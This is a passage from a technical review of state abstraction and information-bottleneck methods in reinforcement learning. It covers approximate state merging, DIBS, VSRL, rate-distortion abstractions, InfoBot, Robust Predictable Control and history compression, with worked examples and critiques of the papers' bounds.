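The proof has a gap, because it treats the chance of wrongly merging one pair of states as the chance of a whole task going wrong. Suppose there are 100 rooms, each with a lever, and in each task only one lever, chosen at random, gives a reward of 1 per pull. The agent can pull the lever where it is or move to a random room. The other 99 rooms have identical action values, so any given pair of rooms agrees in 98 percent of tasks, even though every task has some pairs that differ. At δ = 0.03, the agent therefore merges all the rooms. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0, the formula bounds the expected loss at 9. But the agent can no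 longer recognise the room with the reward and stay there, so its return is at most about 1, compared with about 50 for an agent that knew which room had the reward.

### What the experiments found

Abel, Arumugam and colleagues tested their abstractions in grid worlds with Q-learning and Delayed Q-learning, a variant guaranteed to explore efficiently. In the main experiments, they averaged the learning curves over 100 tasks, with 100 episodes per task.

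| Task family | Abstraction | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Colour Rooms: 11 × 11 grid, goal in one of three corners | learned from solved tasks | faster |
| Upworld: 30 × 11 grid, goal in one of 30 cells in the top row | learned from solved tasks | much faster |
| Four Rooms: 15 × 15 grid without colours | learned, about 200 states reduced to 150 | almost none |
| Four Rooms: 15 × 15 grid without colours | made by hand, one abstract state per room | collapse |

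In Colour Rooms, a paint action gives the whole grid one of four colours at random, and the colour never matters. The colours quadruple the number of states, so an abstraction that ignores them can make the state space much smaller. With Q-learning, the learning curves with and without abstraction had similar slopes by the end, which suggests that the abstraction helped the agent find a comparable policy sooner. With Delayed Q-learning, the transitive abstraction also led to a better policy. When the researchers removed the colours, most of the benefit disappeared. The handmade abstraction probably failed because an agent with one rule for an entire room can't steer towards the doorway.

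The curves leave out the work of building the abstraction. The agent had to solve about 300 tasks before the first measured one, although Colour Rooms has only three possible goals. The method also required the true optimal values for those tasks, which a lifelong agent could only estimate.

A good abstraction can also prevent an agent from learning. Abel shows this with R-Max, an algorithm that explores by assuming that insufficiently tried actions give the maximum reward. The world is a chain of three cells, where staying put earns a reward of 0.001 in the first two cells and 1 in the third. The abstraction merges the first two cells, which still allows the best policy because going right is best in both. But R-Max tries left, right and stay in rotation. Starting in the first cell, it bumps into the wall, moves to the second cell, stays there, moves back to the first and repeats the cycle.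 It never goes right twice in a row, so it never reaches the third cell. After enough trials, it estimates that no action leaves the merged state, so it stays put for 0.001 per step. The value-loss bound applies to the best policy the agent could follow with the merged states, but does not guarantee that the agent will learn that policy.

### When a new task needs a merged distinction

All these results assume that future tasks come from the distribution the agent has already sampled. Suppose a later Colour Rooms task gives a reward at the goal only if the grid is blue, and reaching the goal ends the episode either way. An agent that sees colours paints until the grid turns blue, which takes four attempts on average, and then walks to the goal. An agent that has merged the colours can't tell when the grid is blue, so it succeeds at most one time in four, however long it trains.

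Solving more tasks beforehand would not necessarily help. If blue-only tasks make up 5 percent of the distribution, colour is irrelevant in the other 95 percent, so with δ = 0.1 the agent merges the colours even if it has the exact distribution. Earlier samples also cannot reveal blue-only tasks that first appear after the agent has built its abstraction.

Walsh and colleagues had proposed a more cautious rule, which keeps every variable that mattered in at least one solved task. A single blue-only task would be enough to preserve colour, but after 20 solved tasks the agent would still have a 36 percent chance of never having met one. They acknowledge that their method may drop a necessary variable when the agent has solved few tasks or the new task is rare. Over a long life, the rule would also merge fewer and fewer states, because it would permanently keep any variable that had mattered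 once.

Bisimulation has the same problem because it depends on the reward. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022) gives the example of a robot that learns to open door A. Its abstraction includes only door A, so it is useless for opening door B. The proposed alternative keeps every variable the robot can control, whether or not the current task rewards it. This supports more tasks but merges fewer states, and it would still drop anything the robot cannot control, such as a traffic light.

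Another approach is to measure how far apart two tasks are. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a bound on the loss from using one task's policy in another, which grows in proportion to the distance between the agent's internal descriptions of the two tasks. This does not require a fixed distribution, but the agent must be able to place the new task correctly. Bisimulation metrics can also compare states across tasks, but according to *BIFROST* (2026), they still assume direct access to the underlying state, which agents in large worlds rarely have.

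### Learned abstractions since 2025

The grid worlds of 2018 had a few hundred states and came with exact values, but researchers now train neural networks to find abstractions from camera images. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents VIBES, a method that compresses an agent's history into a short vector that must predict the reward and the next vector. During training, a second network tries to predict the next vector from the full history. If its predictions are better than those made from the compressed vector, the vector lacks something relevant, and training pushes the encoder to include it. The pressure to remove irrelevant detail comes from noise that limits how much the vector can hold, not from this objective.

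The tests of VIBES used six simulated control tasks with background videos, changing colours and a moving camera. After 500,000 steps, its mean return on backgrounds it had not seen in training was 701. The best competing method scored 599, and DreamerV3, which learns by reconstructing its images, scored 277. DBC, an earlier method based on bisimulation, scored 68, so using bisimulation does not guarantee good results. VIBES without the second network still scored 606, which suggests that much of its lead over DreamerV3 comes from not reconstructing the images.

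One robot task involved lifting a cube in front of different rooms. Among the situations that VIBES represented as most similar to a given one, 8 percent had the same room in the background, compared with 41 percent for DreamerV3. DreamerV3 did about equally well at the task but had three times as many parameters. A large enough network can apparently represent the background and still do the task well, so discarding the background matters most when capacity is limited.

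These experiments changed the background but not the reward. Freed and colleagues state that the agent must relearn its representation when the reward changes, because information that is useless in one task may be essential in another. VIBES can therefore help a lifelong agent whose surroundings change while its task stays the same, but its abstraction does not carry over to a new task.

In *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning*, Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2026) let the agent revise its merges instead. Their agent divides a map into squares and uses one rule for each square. It splits a square into quarters if the best action in one quarter looks sufficiently better than the best action for the whole square, and merges the quarters again if the difference is too small. The agent reduced the 256 cells of one 16 × 16 maze to 55 regions. With a higher penalty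 on the number of regions, it used only 34 but ignored two narrow shortcuts. Choosing how coarse to make an abstraction therefore involves a trade-off between rate and distortion.

They then moved the goal, reset everything the agent had learned about values and actions, and kept only its division of the map. In tests on 40 random grids and a 128 × 128 map of Martian terrain, this agent learned the new task faster than agents that started without a division. It divided the map more finely around the new goal and merged regions that no longer needed the detail. Some areas near the old goal stayed too finely divided because the agent rarely tried other actions there. The walls and terrain did not change, so the experiment shows that an abstraction can carry over to a new goal on a familiar map, which is much easier than carrying over to an arbitrary new task.

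The agent could split its squares again because it still observed its exact position at every step. *Context-Sensitive Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions* (2025) also relies on detailed experience, regrouping the original states inside an abstract state when they differ too much. An agent that stores only abstract states, such as a language-model agent that keeps a compact state and deletes its history, could make finer distinctions in new experience but could not recover them from old experience.

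## Choosing how coarse an abstraction should be

The methods in the previous section need a tolerance, such as ε or a bucket width, before the agent can merge states. *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning* (Abel, Arumugam and colleagues, 2019) replaces the tolerance with a penalty for lost value and uses an algorithm to find the abstraction. In apprenticeship learning, the agent can watch an expert, and the paper studies how few abstract states the agent needs to do about as well as the expert.

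### A price on lost value

Ideally, the algorithm would find the abstraction φ that minimises

|S_φ| + β E[ V_E(s) − V_φ(s) ].

Here |S_φ| is the number of abstract states, V_E(s) is the value of state s under the expert's policy, and V_φ(s) is its value under the best policy that the merged states allow. The average is over the states the expert visits. The weight β determines how much value an extra abstract state must preserve to be worth adding. At β = 20, for example, it must preserve more than 0.05 of value on average.

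Abel and colleagues know of no efficient way to minimise this, so they minimise a substitute:

H(S_φ) + β E[ D( π_E(·|s) ‖ π_φ(·|φ(s)) ) ].

H(S_φ) is the entropy of the abstract state. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ π_E(a|s) log [ π_E(a|s) / π_φ(a|φ(s)) ],

which is zero when the merged policy π_φ chooses each action as often as the expert's policy π_E does, and grows as the two policies move apart. The substitute is an information bottleneck in which the relevant variable is the expert's action.

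Two inequalities connect the substitute to the original goal. Low entropy limits the number of abstract states that the agent uses with more than negligible frequency, and an average divergence of k supposedly limits the lost value to √(2k) times the largest possible value. The second inequality is wrong as stated because its proof doesn't account for repeated mistakes. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it leaves a room, and nothing from then on. At γ = 0.99, an expert who always stays has a return of 100, while an agent that leaves with probability 0.01 at each step has a return of about 50. The divergence is only 0.01, so the formula gives a maximum loss of about 14, but the real loss is about 50. A correct bound needs another factor of about 1/(1 − γ), like the bound for approximate merging. The evidence for the substitute is therefore mainly experimental.

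### How DIBS finds the abstraction

The algorithm is called DIBS, for Deterministic Information Bottleneck for State abstraction. It adapts the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm of 1972, which computes the best lossy code for a known source and a known distortion. That algorithm alternates between two updates:

p(m) ← Σ p(x) p(m|x) and p(m|x) ∝ p(m) exp(−β d(x, m)).

One update computes how often the code uses each codeword m. The other reassigns the source values x, favouring codewords that are common and cause little distortion. Repeating the two updates leads to the best code for the chosen β.

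In DIBS the source values are states and the codewords are labels for abstract states. The distortion depends on the policy attached to each label, so the algorithm has to update that policy too:

1. Give every state a random label, and give every label a starting policy and a share of the expert's visits.
2. Move each state s to the label z with the highest score, log ρ(z) − β D( π_E(·|s) ‖ π(·|z) ), where ρ(z) is the label's share of visits.
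3. Recompute the shares.
4. Set each label's policy to the average of the expert's action probabilities in its states, weighted by visits.
5. Repeat from step 2 until nothing changes by more than a small threshold.

Suppose label A covers half of the visits and its policy has a divergence of 0.3 from the expert's in some state. Label B covers a tenth of the visits and has a divergence of 0.05 in the same state. Each label's score is the natural logarithm of its share of visits minus β times its divergence. At β = 1, A scores −0.99 and B scores −2.35, so the state is assigned to A even though B's policy is closer to the expert's. At β = 10, the scores are −3.69 and −2.80, so the state is assigned to B. A label that loses states also loses visits, which counts against it in the next round, so many labels end up empty. Unlike Blahut–Arimoto, DIBS may stop at a local optimum.

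### Four abstract states for four rooms

Abel and colleagues tested DIBS on an 11 × 11 grid divided into four rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner. The expert followed the optimal policy but took a random action 5 percent of the time. At β = 0 the algorithm merged the whole grid into one state, which lost about 0.45 in value on average over 500 runs. At β = 1 it did almost as well as the expert, and the example shown groups roughly 100 open cells into four abstract states. The examples for β = 2 and β = 20 have five and nine abstract states, although almost no lost value remained to be recovered.

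The four abstract states correspond roughly to the four actions, with one region for "move up", another for "move right" and so on. DIBS therefore comes close to merging states by best action alone, the criterion in the previous section that performed worst when the task changed.

Merging states can also limit learning on the original task. In a later experiment, Abel gave DIBS abstractions to a Q-learning agent in the same grid. Within 100 episodes, the agent did better with the abstraction for β = 1 than with coarser or finer ones. By 1,000 episodes, Q-learning without abstraction had overtaken all of them, because it can eventually find the optimal policy, while an agent with merged states can find only the best policy those states allow. The right coarseness thus depends on how much experience the agent has, and a fixed β cannot adjust for this.

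### Where the expert comes from

The main objection to DIBS is that it needs a good policy to determine which differences between states matter, and an agent that is still learning does not have one. DIBS also weights states by how often the expert visits them, and these frequencies stay fixed only because the expert chooses every action.

Abel suggests that the agent's own policy from an earlier episode could replace the expert's. The visit frequencies would then shift as the agent learned. Abel proves that if the action probabilities of two policies differ by a total of at most Δ in every state, their discounted visit frequencies differ by a total of at most Δγ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 this bound is 99Δ, so even a policy change of 0.01 could shift the frequencies by up to 0.99, out of a possible 2. The agent also risks making its early ignorance permanent. If its first policy ignores a useful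 lever, nothing in the DIBS objective favors keeping the lever's position.

### Choosing a simpler world to learn

*Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) describes an agent that learns without an expert. The agent starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible rules of its world, and updates these beliefs after every episode. In a standard method called posterior sampling, an agent draws one possible world from its beliefs before each episode and follows the best policy for that world until the episode ends. An agent using this method keeps trying to learn everything about its world, including details that hardly affect its reward.

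They give the example of a world made of many smaller worlds running side by side, in which the nth gives a reward of at most 1/n per step. They suggest that the agent could concentrate on the first few. But these rewards shrink so slowly that worlds 1,001 to 1,000,000 could together give nearly as much as the first 1,000. The idea works better if the nth world gives at most 1/2ⁿ, because all the worlds after the tenth then together add less than 0.001 per step.

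Their algorithm, Value-equivalent Sampling for Reinforcement Learning (VSRL), adds a compression step. Before each episode the agent looks for a simplified world M̃ that

minimises I(M*; M̃) subject to E[ d(M*, M̃) ] ≤ D,

where M* is the true world, about which the agent is uncertain. It then draws a possible world from its beliefs, converts it into a simplified version and follows the best policy for that version. Because the beliefs change after every episode, the agent recomputes the compression each time.

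The distortion d measures how much two worlds disagree about value. Given a policy and a guess at the value of every state, each world implies an estimate for the current state, which is the expected reward plus the expected value of the next state. The distortion is the largest squared difference between the two worlds' estimates, over all states and over a chosen set of policies and value guesses. If the set contains every policy and every guess, only the true world has zero distortion, so the agent can simplify without loss only if the set is smaller. Another version compares just the optimal action values:

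d(M, M̂) = max | Q*_M(s, a) − Q*_M̂(s, a) |²,

where the maximum covers all states, actions and time steps.

The guarantee concerns regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with following the best policy from the start. For K episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and the distortion based on optimal action values, the expected regret is at most

√( Γ K R(D) ) + 2K(H + 1)√D.

R(D) is the information about the true world that the simplified one must contain, given the agent's initial beliefs. Γ is an upper bound on the squared loss in an episode divided by the information gained, so it limits how much reward the agent can give up to learn a given amount. The left-hand term is the reward lost while learning the simplified world. It grows more slowly than the number of episodes, K, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The right-hand term is the reward lost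 because the world has been simplified, and this loss may continue in every episode. With 10-step episodes, keeping it below 0.1 per episode requires √D to be at most about 0.0045, which is small compared with values that can reach 10.

If the agent can acquire only R bits, the bound becomes

√( Γ K R ) + 2K(H + 1)√D(R),

where D(R) is the lowest distortion possible with R bits. A larger R raises the cost of learning and lowers the price of simplifying. To the extent that the bound is a good guide, an agent with few episodes ahead should aim for a coarse model and one with many should aim for a finer one. This fits the Q-learning results, where the benefit of a coarse abstraction disappeared with more episodes.

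Arumugam and Van Roy assume that Γ has a fixed upper limit, leave the proof to later work, and report no experiments. Another problem for a lifelong agent is that the R bits limit what the agent tries to learn without reducing its memory. VSRL still keeps its complete history and its full beliefs about the world, and uses both to compute each simplification. The guarantee also covers only a world whose rules stay the same across episodes.

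### Refining when learning stops paying

*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) starts with a coarse abstraction and refines it during learning. The method merges actions as well as states. In walking, for example, "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left one is planted, and the left leg when the right one is planted. Relabeling the actions lets the abstraction treat these two situations as the same, which is impossible with the original action names. The encoders are also "soft", meaning they can assign a state or action to several labels with different probabilities.

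The method rests on an error certificate, an upper bound on how wrong the agent's value estimates V can be:

max |V(s) − V*(s)| ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

The learning error, or Bellman residual, is the largest change that another round of planning would make to the abstract values. Encoding a state and then decoding it gives some state that stands in for the original. The abstraction error is the average distance between a state and its stand-ins, for the state where that average is largest. This distance is a graded form of bisimulation. It adds the difference in rewards to γ times the difference in where the actions lead, and matches each action in one state with the most similar action in the other.

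More planning can reduce the learning error but not the abstraction error. When the two are equal, even perfect planning would only halve the bound. Rosas therefore proposes that the agent refine its abstraction as soon as the learning error falls to the level of the abstraction error.

The following example uses invented numbers. The discount factor is 0.9, and each round of planning removes a tenth of the learning error. This error rises after each refinement because the agent has not yet learned separate values for the states it has just split.

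| Rounds so far | Abstraction | Learning error | Abstraction error | Bound on value error | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | coarse | 1.00 | 0.30 | 13.0 | plan |
| 12 | coarse | 0.28 | 0.30 | 5.8 | refine |
| 12 | medium | 0.35 | 0.10 | 4.5 | plan |
| 24 | medium | 0.099 | 0.10 | 2.0 | refine |
| 24 | fine | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.4 | plan |
| 42 | fine | 0.018 | 0.02 | 0.4 | stop |

With the coarse abstraction alone, the bound could never fall below 3.0. An agent that started with the fine one would reach the same accuracy in 38 rounds, but each round would take more work. If a round takes 20 units of work on the coarse abstraction, 100 on the medium one and 500 on the fine one, the adaptive agent uses 10,440 units and the agent that starts fine uses 19,000. These totals leave out the work of building the abstractions.

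Rosas builds these abstractions by minimising the information that the labels keep about states and actions, plus β times the average distance between each state-action pair and its stand-in. The solver is another Blahut–Arimoto iteration. To refine an abstraction, Rosas raises β and solves again, starting from the old values.

### What the adaptive rule kept

Rosas tested the rule on three small tasks. In this version of Four Rooms, the state includes which of four goals is active. Taxi is the passenger task from the previous section. In DoorKey, the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. For each task, the table describes the first abstraction in the sequence to yield an optimal policy. Sizes are fractions of the original number of state-action pairs, and the last column expresses these fractions in bits.

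| Task | State-action pairs | Exact merging of pairs | Adaptive rule (states × actions) | Bits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 0.952 | 0.318 = 0.368 × 0.864 | 9.0 of 10.7 |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 0.333 | 0.159 = 0.665 × 0.239 | 8.9 of 11.6 |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 0.201 | 0.133 = 0.373 × 0.357 | 7.3 of 10.2 |

Exact merging of states alone did not help in any task. The adaptive rule compressed mostly states in Four Rooms and mostly actions in Taxi, where picking up and dropping off a passenger matter in only a few places. The coarsest abstractions in Taxi also lost too much information, and performance improved only at fairly high rates.

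The savings look smaller in bits than as fractions. In Four Rooms, the agent kept the equivalent of 153 of its 416 states, whereas DIBS needed about four abstract states for a single-goal version of the task. Besides the extra goals, a likely reason for the difference is that Rosas's distance compares the rewards and consequences of every action, while DIBS only has to reproduce what the expert does.

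Another test used a ring of two to seven computers, which failed more often when their neighbours were down. The agent could reboot one computer at a time. As the ring grew, the agent needed a smaller fraction of the state-action information to reach 99 percent of the full return. Its abstract states mostly recorded local patterns of failure, which suggests that larger problems may allow more compression if they consist of similar parts.

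Instead of an expert, these experiments rely on exact knowledge of the world's rules, which a learning agent also lacks. Rosas computed all distances and returns from the known rewards and transitions. For Taxi, the full distance matrix has about 9 million entries, while 100 rounds of ordinary planning take about 300,000 updates. On a task this small, building the abstraction takes more computation than it can save. An agent would also need to know the optimal return to tell that the abstractions in the table are good enough.

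The certificate uses the abstraction error of the worst state, but the switching rule in the experiments also departs from this by averaging the error over all state-action pairs, which is easier to compute. If one of the 416 states in Four Rooms had an error of 1 and the others had none, the average over states would be 0.0024. The agent would then keep planning with the coarse abstraction long after the certificate required a finer one.

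Because β only increases, the agent never re-merges states it has separated. If its task changed, it would have to learn the new task at the resolution it had reached for the old one. Guan and colleagues' map-dividing agent, by contrast, could merge regions that no longer needed detail.

### From tables to image streams

An agent that learns from camera images cannot list its states or compute the distance between every pair. Rosas proposes estimating both the learning error and the abstraction error from samples, using learned measures of similarity. However, random rewards and transitions make individual predictions wrong even when the values are right. If the agent mistook this noise for learning error, its estimate of that error might never fall to the level of the abstraction error, and it would then never refine the abstraction. Samples also cannot reveal the worst state if the agent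 has not visited it.

VSRL faces other obstacles. Arumugam and Van Roy point out that there is still no efficient way to represent uncertainty about a whole world with large neural networks. Computing the best compression is an open problem when the simplified worlds vary continuously, and the agent would also have to find an optimal policy for every world it samples.

Abel and colleagues tested a method related to DIBS that works on images. They trained a network to compress four consecutive screens of the Atari game Breakout into a noisy code of 25 numbers and predict an expert's action from it. With a higher β, the agent scored better, and a picture reconstructed from its code showed the paddle and bricks more clearly. Its score levelled off below the expert's, and Abel and colleagues suspect that the code was too small. The expert, itself a trained network, controlled the game throughout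 training, so the experiment did not test whether an agent can choose its own level of detail while it is still learning to play.

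## Policies that pay for each bit of information they use

The abstractions in the previous section depended on an expert or on known rules. An agent can do without both if, while it learns, it loses some reward for each bit of information it uses. The designer sets the penalty per bit, and the agent benefits from using a piece of information only if doing so adds more reward than the penalty removes.

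### A price on knowing the goal

Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, apply such a price to an agent that pursues a different goal in each episode. The agent receives a description of its goal G at the start, and its policy π(a|s, g) depends on both the state and the goal. Training maximises

E[reward] − β I(A; G | S).

The second term is the information that the agent's action A gives about its goal to an observer who already sees the state S. This objective preserves whatever information earns enough reward, whereas the information bottleneck of Tishby and colleagues preserves information about a chosen target.

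The penalty can also be written as

I(A; G | S) = E[ log₂ π(A|S, G) − log₂ π₀(A|S) ].

Here π₀ is the default policy, which averages the agent's action probabilities over the goals it may have in that state. It describes what an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal would expect it to do. The objective penalizes the average difference between what the agent does and what this observer would expect.

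Take a T-maze in which the goal is equally likely to be in the left or the right arm. In the corridor the agent walks forward whatever its goal, so the two policies agree and the charge is log₂(1/1) = 0. At the junction it turns towards its goal, while the default policy turns each way half of the time, so the charge is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. After the turn the charge is zero again, because the agent enters an arm only if its goal is there. (Goyal and colleagues define π₀ as an average over all goals, which gives the right charge only where the agent's position reveals nothing about its goal.)

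When an agent is penalized for using information about its goal, its best policy sometimes turns the wrong way. If a correct turn earns 1, a wrong turn earns −1, and each bit of goal information carries a penalty of β, the best probability p of turning correctly satisfies p/(1 − p) = 2^(2/β). The agent turns correctly 94 percent of the time at β = 0.5 and 67 percent of the time at β = 2.

### Estimating the charge

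Computing π₀ means averaging over every possible goal, which is often impractical. Goyal and colleagues therefore split the policy in two. An encoder turns the state and the goal into a code Z, and a decoder chooses the action from the state and Z. Everything the action reveals about the goal has to pass through the code, so

I(A; G | S) ≤ I(Z; G | S) = E[ log p(Z|S, G) − log p(Z|S) ].

The last term still averages over goals. They replace it with a fixed distribution q, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the charge becomes

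E[ log p(Z|S, G) − log q(Z) ] = I(Z; G | S) + E[ D( p(Z|S) ‖ q(Z) ) ].

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so the new penalty is at least as large as the true one. Reward minus the new penalty is therefore a lower bound on the original objective, and training maximises this bound.

The bound can be loose. Suppose the code is a single number, and the encoder outputs +1 for a left goal and −1 for a right goal, plus noise with standard deviation 0.3. The decoder then confuses the two less than once in 2,000 times, so the code carries almost exactly one bit. The bound, however, is ½(1² + 0.3² − 1 − ln 0.3²) = 1.25 nats, or 1.80 bits. In the corridor, the encoder can output the same standard Gaussian for both goals, which makes the bound zero.

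### Junctions as places to explore

Goyal and colleagues use the term "decision states" for the states where the agent departs from its default policy. In the T-maze, only the junction is a decision state, although every square of the maze would be a bottleneck state under some definitions.

Decision states are useful for exploration because several routes lead away from each of them. After training an agent in small mazes, Goyal and colleagues freeze its encoder and use the charge as a bonus for a new agent in larger mazes. The new agent's reward is

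reward from the maze + (β / √c(s)) × charge in state s,

where c(s) counts the visits to s. By the hundredth visit the bonus has fallen to a tenth of its first value. Information that cost the first agent reward now earns reward for the second, which learns to head for places that look like junctions or doorways.

The first experiment used the penalty without the bonus. Agents trained to find an object in one of nine small connected rooms, then attempted the same task with larger rooms. In the largest rooms, the penalised agent succeeded in 61 percent of episodes and an ordinary goal-conditioned agent in 36 percent. Without the penalty, the same two-part network succeeded in 24 percent, so the improvement came from the penalty and not from the two-part design. The penalised agent had learned to go straight from doorway to doorway, which works in rooms of any size as long as the agent can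 see a whole room at once.

For the exploration test, the encoder came from mazes of two rooms. The figures are success rates in longer mazes.

| Method | 3 rooms | 5 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| No exploration bonus | 0% | 0% |
| VIME, a bonus for learning about the world's dynamics | 54% | 0% |
| Bonus for rarely visited states | 95% | 0% |
| Curiosity, a bonus for prediction errors | 95% | 54% |
| Bonus for decision states | 90% | 85% |

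The comparison favours the last method in two ways. Its encoder had already been trained on two-room mazes, while the other bonuses used no earlier tasks. A lifelong agent would also have this advantage, but the table doesn't count the extra training. Goyal and colleagues also tried five values of β in each grid environment and plotted the best. The competing methods date from 2018 or earlier, so the table shows that decision states were a good idea at the time, but not how the method would rank now.

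InfoBot compresses only the goal. The agent can use everything it observes about its surroundings without penalty, so InfoBot does not reduce the stream of observations.

### A price on surprises

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, charge for observations instead. Their method, RPC, trains three networks together:

1. An encoder φ(z|s) turns the current observation s into a code z.
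2. A latent predictor m(z′|z, a) predicts the next code from the current code and action.
3. A policy π(a|z) chooses the action from the code alone.

After each step the agent receives

r + λ [ log m(z′|z, a) − log φ(z′|s′) ],

where s′ and z′ are the next observation and its code. On average, the bracket is minus the number of bits that the observation added to what the predictor already expected. Eysenbach and colleagues compare this to paying for the whole code and getting a refund for the predicted part. If the predictor gives the next code the same distribution as the encoder does, the agent pays nothing. An ordinary bottleneck compares each code with a fixed distribution, as InfoBot does, so the agent pays again for facts it could have predicted. The designer sets a budget of bits, and training adjusts the price λ until the agent keeps to it.

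An agent can also reduce this penalty by acting differently. In a simulated driving task, agents with a small information budget overtook fewer cars, because overtaking requires precise information about the other cars' positions. In another task, they left a longer gap to the car in front. The agent used more bits when another car was within 15 metres, and it avoided this by staying more than 30 metres behind. This is safer, but the same penalty would discourage any valuable activity that needs close attention.

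On the simulated Walker robot, with 0.3 bits per observation, the returns were:

| Method | Return |
|---|---|
| RPC | 3,562 |
| Bottleneck with a recurrent network | 1,978 |
| Ordinary bottlenecks, each observation coded separately | about 530 |

RPC also earned more reward than the alternatives at the same bit rate in almost all of the other five tasks, two of which used camera images. Walking is repetitive, so once a two-legged robot has established a rhythm, the predictor can probably supply most of each code. This may explain how a rate as low as 0.3 bits is enough to control the robot.

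The predictor also helps when observations go missing. Eysenbach and colleagues removed each observation with a fixed probability and let the agent use the predicted code in its place. On two simulated robots, RPC did about as well as the other methods when nothing was missing, and got more reward than they did as the share of missing observations grew. The other methods included standard policies with separately trained predictors, so having a predictor was not enough to match RPC. In RPC, the policy also learns to stay in situations that the predictor handles well.

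They prove that an agent that stops observing altogether loses at most

R_max √(C/2)

of its expected return, where R_max is the largest possible return and C is the discounted number of nats it would have used in an episode. This says little about the experiments. At 0.3 bits per observation and γ = 0.99, C is about 21 nats and the bound is more than three times R_max.

The bit rate in RPC measures how strongly the agent's codes depend on what it observes, not how much the agent reads or computes. The encoder processes the whole observation at every step, even if it extracts only a third of a bit, and the network that estimates future reward sees the uncompressed state during training. A low rate would therefore make a lifelong agent less reliant on details that may change, but it would not directly save storage. In tests with a four-legged robot, agents with few bits coped with a heavier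 body and lower friction better than an uncompressed agent did. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that agents with few bits often earn less reward on the task they trained for.

### Ten observations, counted by hand

A short sequence shows why prediction saves so much. An agent walks through two corridors in a row. Each begins with an arrow pointing left or right, continues with three plain walls and ends at a junction, so the agent observes

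left arrow, wall, wall, wall, junction, right arrow, wall, wall, wall, junction.

There are four possible observations, so recording each one separately with a fixed-length code takes two bits a step. A code fitted to the frequencies is shorter on average, because walls make up six of the ten observations and take only −log₂ 0.6 = 0.74 bits each. Under a surprise charge, the charge for an observation is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave it. A predictor that knows the layout is uncertain only about the arrows. The last column is for a predictor that gives the observation it expects a probability of 15/16 and divides the rest equally among the others. When it expects an arrow, it splits the 15/16 equally between the two arrows.

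| Observation | Fixed length | Fitted to frequencies | Surprise, perfect predictor | Surprise, imperfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arrows | 4 bits | 6.64 bits | 2 bits | 2.19 bits |
| 6 walls | 12 bits | 4.42 bits | 0 bits | 0.56 bits |
| 2 junctions | 4 bits | 4.64 bits | 0 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Total | 20 bits | 15.71 bits | 2 bits | 2.93 bits |

An agent could also save bits by recording only the arrows. With a code fitted to frequencies, it would still need 9.22 bits, because it has to record the absence of an arrow at each of the other eight steps. The surprise charge removes the bits used to record these absences. If the second junction came one step early, the imperfect predictor would have given it a probability of only 1/48, and the surprise charge for it would be 5.58 bits.

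### Passing on only what was unexpected

*Learning Complex, Extended Sequences Using the Principle of History Compression* (Schmidhuber, 1992) used the same idea three decades before RPC. A first neural network tries to predict each input from the previous ones. A second, slower network receives only the inputs the first failed to predict, along with their time steps. In the corridor example, the second network would receive the left arrow at step 1 and the right arrow at step 6, so it would have to relate two inputs instead of ten.

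Unlike RPC, this scheme is lossless. Anyone who has the first network, its starting state and the list of exceptions can run the network forward, correct it at each exception and recover the whole sequence. The time steps of the exceptions matter because two different sequences can produce the same exceptions at different times. However, Schmidhuber's *Learning Unambiguous Reduced Sequence Descriptions* notes that many practical tasks do not need the time steps.

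The shorter sequence was meant to make learning easier. Recurrent networks of the time had trouble connecting events many steps apart, because the training signal weakened as it passed back through the steps. In one test, where the relevant events were 20 steps apart, conventional training showed no improvement after more than a million sequences, whereas most runs of the two-network system needed fewer than 5,000. The first network, the "automatizer", also learned to predict the internal state of the second, the "chunker". This gave it the chunker's memory of distant events, so it could predict more of its own inputs and passed on fewer and fewer of them. Recurrent networks have improved a great deal since, so the size of this advantage is now of historical interest.

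An agent that never stops learning would have trouble keeping the scheme lossless. The old sequence can be reconstructed from the exceptions only with the network that made the predictions, and only if its weights have not changed since. In the version with many levels, Schmidhuber stopped training each network before adding the next, to avoid instability. A lifelong agent would have to do the same, or store a copy of the old predictor with each part of its record. In the two-network version, the automatizer keeps learning, and Schmidhuber concedes that it might unlearn earlier predictions.

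Some recent world models, networks that predict what will happen next, also predict codes instead of pixels. According to *JEDI* (2026), the usual training loss for these predictions is one part of an information bottleneck objective. Training on that loss alone doesn't explicitly optimise the whole objective, so a model that predicts codes won't necessarily compress its input as a bottleneck would.

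### A cap instead of a price

A designer can also limit the size of the code directly. In *Representation Learning in Deep RL via Discrete Information Bottleneck*, Islam, Zang and colleagues (2022) divide an encoder's output into G groups and replace each group with the nearest of L stored vectors. The code can then take at most Lᴳ values, so it holds at most G log₂ L bits. With 8 groups and 16 vectors, the limit is 32 bits. Their method, RepDIB, can add a Gaussian bottleneck like InfoBot's before this step to encourage the encoder to use fewer of the available values.

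They tested the cap on recorded play from four Atari games, after attaching an irrelevant photograph to every frame. The photograph changed from one episode to the next. The average scores over five runs were:

| Game | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 11.4 | 12.8 |
| Qbert | 878.6 | 1,100.0 |
| Breakout | 19.8 | 41.8 |
| Seaquest | 915.2 | 1,058.4 |

Only the difference in Breakout was clearly larger than the variation between runs. In Qbert, that variation was almost as large as the scores. On a separate set of recorded control tasks, the cap helped when the background contained distracting images but otherwise made little difference.

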